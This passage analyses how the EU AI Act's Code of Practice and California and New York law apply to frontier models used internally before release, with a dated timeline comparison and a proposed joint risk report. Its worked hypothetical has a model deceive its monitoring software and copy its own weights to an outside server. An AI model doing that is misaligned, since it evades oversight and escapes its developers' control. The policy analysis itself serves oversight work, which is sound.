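The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

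Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though they may choose another method. Its safety chapter calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, at two levels of effort.

The lighter level is quick evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that the developer must set and justify in its framework. The code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power used to run the model, or what the model can access. A developer could require tests on the day staff first get access and again when the model gets agentic tools. It could also tie every trigger to training compute and have none when staff use begins, provided it can justify that choice.

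In the full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must do all this "at least before placing the model on the market", so staff can use the model before the assessment is complete. The developer must repeat the assessment later if something undermines its conclusions.

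Under another measure, by contrast, developers commit to proceed with the development, release or "use" of a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and the glossary defines use to include the developer's own. They must consider at least the results of identifying and analysing the risks, which include state-of-the-art evaluations. Taken literally, this bars staff from using a new model until most of the full assessment is done. Under the code's own terms, readers should also interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

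The same sentence also covers development. Nobody can fully assess a model before training it, so the sentence can't require a complete assessment before every activity it mentions. A more workable reading is that the developer must make a reasoned judgement at each stage that the risk is acceptable, based on the evidence available then, with a safety margin for what it doesn't know. On that reading, giving staff access to a model without judging the risk at all would break the commitment, but giving them access after a day of checks might not.

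The developer then describes its work in a Model Report, which it must send to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. The report must explain how the developer has used the model, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models. Regulators would therefore learn that staff had used the model before its assessment was finished, but probably only after that period had ended.

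### Whether EU law covers purely internal use

The code's lifecycle duties also cover the development of a model that later goes on sale in Europe. It is unclear whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply at all to a model used only inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

The dispute arises because the AI Act treats models and systems differently. A system, such as a coding tool, combines a model with the software that makes it usable. The Act applies to a system once a provider puts it into service, which can mean supplying it "for own use in the Union". It applies to a general-purpose model only once the provider places it on the market. The same distinction appears in the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

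*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, gives two arguments that the Act may nonetheless cover internal use. The first is that placing a model on the market means supplying it for use in a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, and this could include a company's use of a model in its own business. The second, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, is that staff rarely use a bare model and instead use a tool built around it. Once the company puts that tool into service, Recital 97 (part of the Act's explanatory introduction) treats the model inside it as being on the market.

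Recital 97 also supports the other side, because it excludes a company's own model when used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights. A model that sorts expense claims would probably be excluded, but it is much harder to argue that writing the code for a commercial chatbot is inessential.

A separate exemption covers models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer could try to claim it for a model used only for AI research, even though that is among the riskiest uses. The claim would be weak if the model also writes product code or the company intends to sell it. Apollo Research adds that training and experiments before any deployment, internal or external, fall outside the Act, so it wouldn't apply to a small group testing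 a model in a sandbox.

Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will interpret use "in the Union". A company might try to avoid the issue by denying its European offices access to the new model, but the Act can also apply when people in Europe use the output of a system located elsewhere.

According to Pistillo, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. This supports his reading that the obligations cover internal use, and the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. But they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. Pistillo's reading seems the better one for a model that staff across a company use in their daily work, mainly because the opposite reading would exempt a developer's most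 powerful model for as long as the developer chose not to sell it.

### One model under all three regimes

Suppose a large developer has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin, follows the EU code, and reports to California and New York at the end of each quarter. Staff in all three offices start using a new model on February 1, 2027, when all three regimes will be in force. On February 10, the security team discovers that the model has deceived the monitoring software and copied its own weights to an outside server. The company contains the problem and makes its capability determination on March 15, six weeks after first use. It releases the model on April 12.

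| Date | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1: staff use begins | Follow the company's own framework on reviewing assessments, if the use is "extensive" | The same, with a disclosure statement already on file | Run quick tests if the company set a trigger point here, and judge the risk acceptable |
| February 10: the company discovers the incident | Report by February 25 | Report by February 13 | Report by February 15 |
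| March 15: determination | Apply the safeguards in the framework | The same | Add safeguards before proceeding if the risk is unacceptable |
| March 31: end of quarter | Send a summary of any internal-use assessment | The same | Nothing new |
| April 12: public release | Publish a transparency report | The same | Have the full assessment complete and give the AI Office a Model Report |

The two American deadlines apply if the incident shows materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be hard to deny in this case. The European deadline is five days because the code classifies a model copying out its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

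Without the incident, the company would not have to tell any government about the model until March 31, 58 days after staff began to use it, and the states would then receive only a summary. If the company finished its assessment on April 1, a day after sending that summary, the next summary would go out on June 30, day 149. If it also decided not to release the model, the duties in the last row would not apply unless its internal use counted as placing the model on the European market.

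A longer pending period would give the states more chances to learn of the model. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. A quarterly schedule would allow about two summaries in that time, if the company had assessed the model by then.

### A single report for all three regimes

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a 2026 guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a single internal-use risk report meant to satisfy all three regimes. The institute interprets all three as already requiring such reports. The American statutes require somewhat less, since a company must only send a summary of any assessment it has made.

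The main change would be that a developer would write the report when it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, instead of waiting for the end of the quarter. In the example above, the report would be due around February 1, based on whatever evidence the company had by then.

The report would include indicators of means, motive and opportunity, both for the model itself and for a malicious insider.

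A separate report for every snapshot would take up the time of the people who run the safety tests, and Hochul complained that New York's original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. The institute's scheme reduces the burden by using one report for all three regimes and generally limiting it to the most capable or riskiest internal model. The remaining work seems modest next to what developers already put into system cards. But the company would still decide whether a new model was "substantially" more capable, so it could avoid a report by treating a large improvement as several small ones.

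Confidentiality is a more serious problem, because a report that explains which employees can access the weights, or which actions the monitors tend to miss, would help a thief or a disgruntled insider. The institute therefore intends the indicators on insiders mainly for regulators and would leave them out of any public summary. California goes further and keeps all its internal-use summaries confidential.

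Secrecy can also hide details that would change an expert's mind. METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the public version of its Risk Report left out. A regulator could keep such details confidential and still require developers to publish the date staff first used each new model and the date the company finished assessing it. New York's new office already has the power to consider such a rule.
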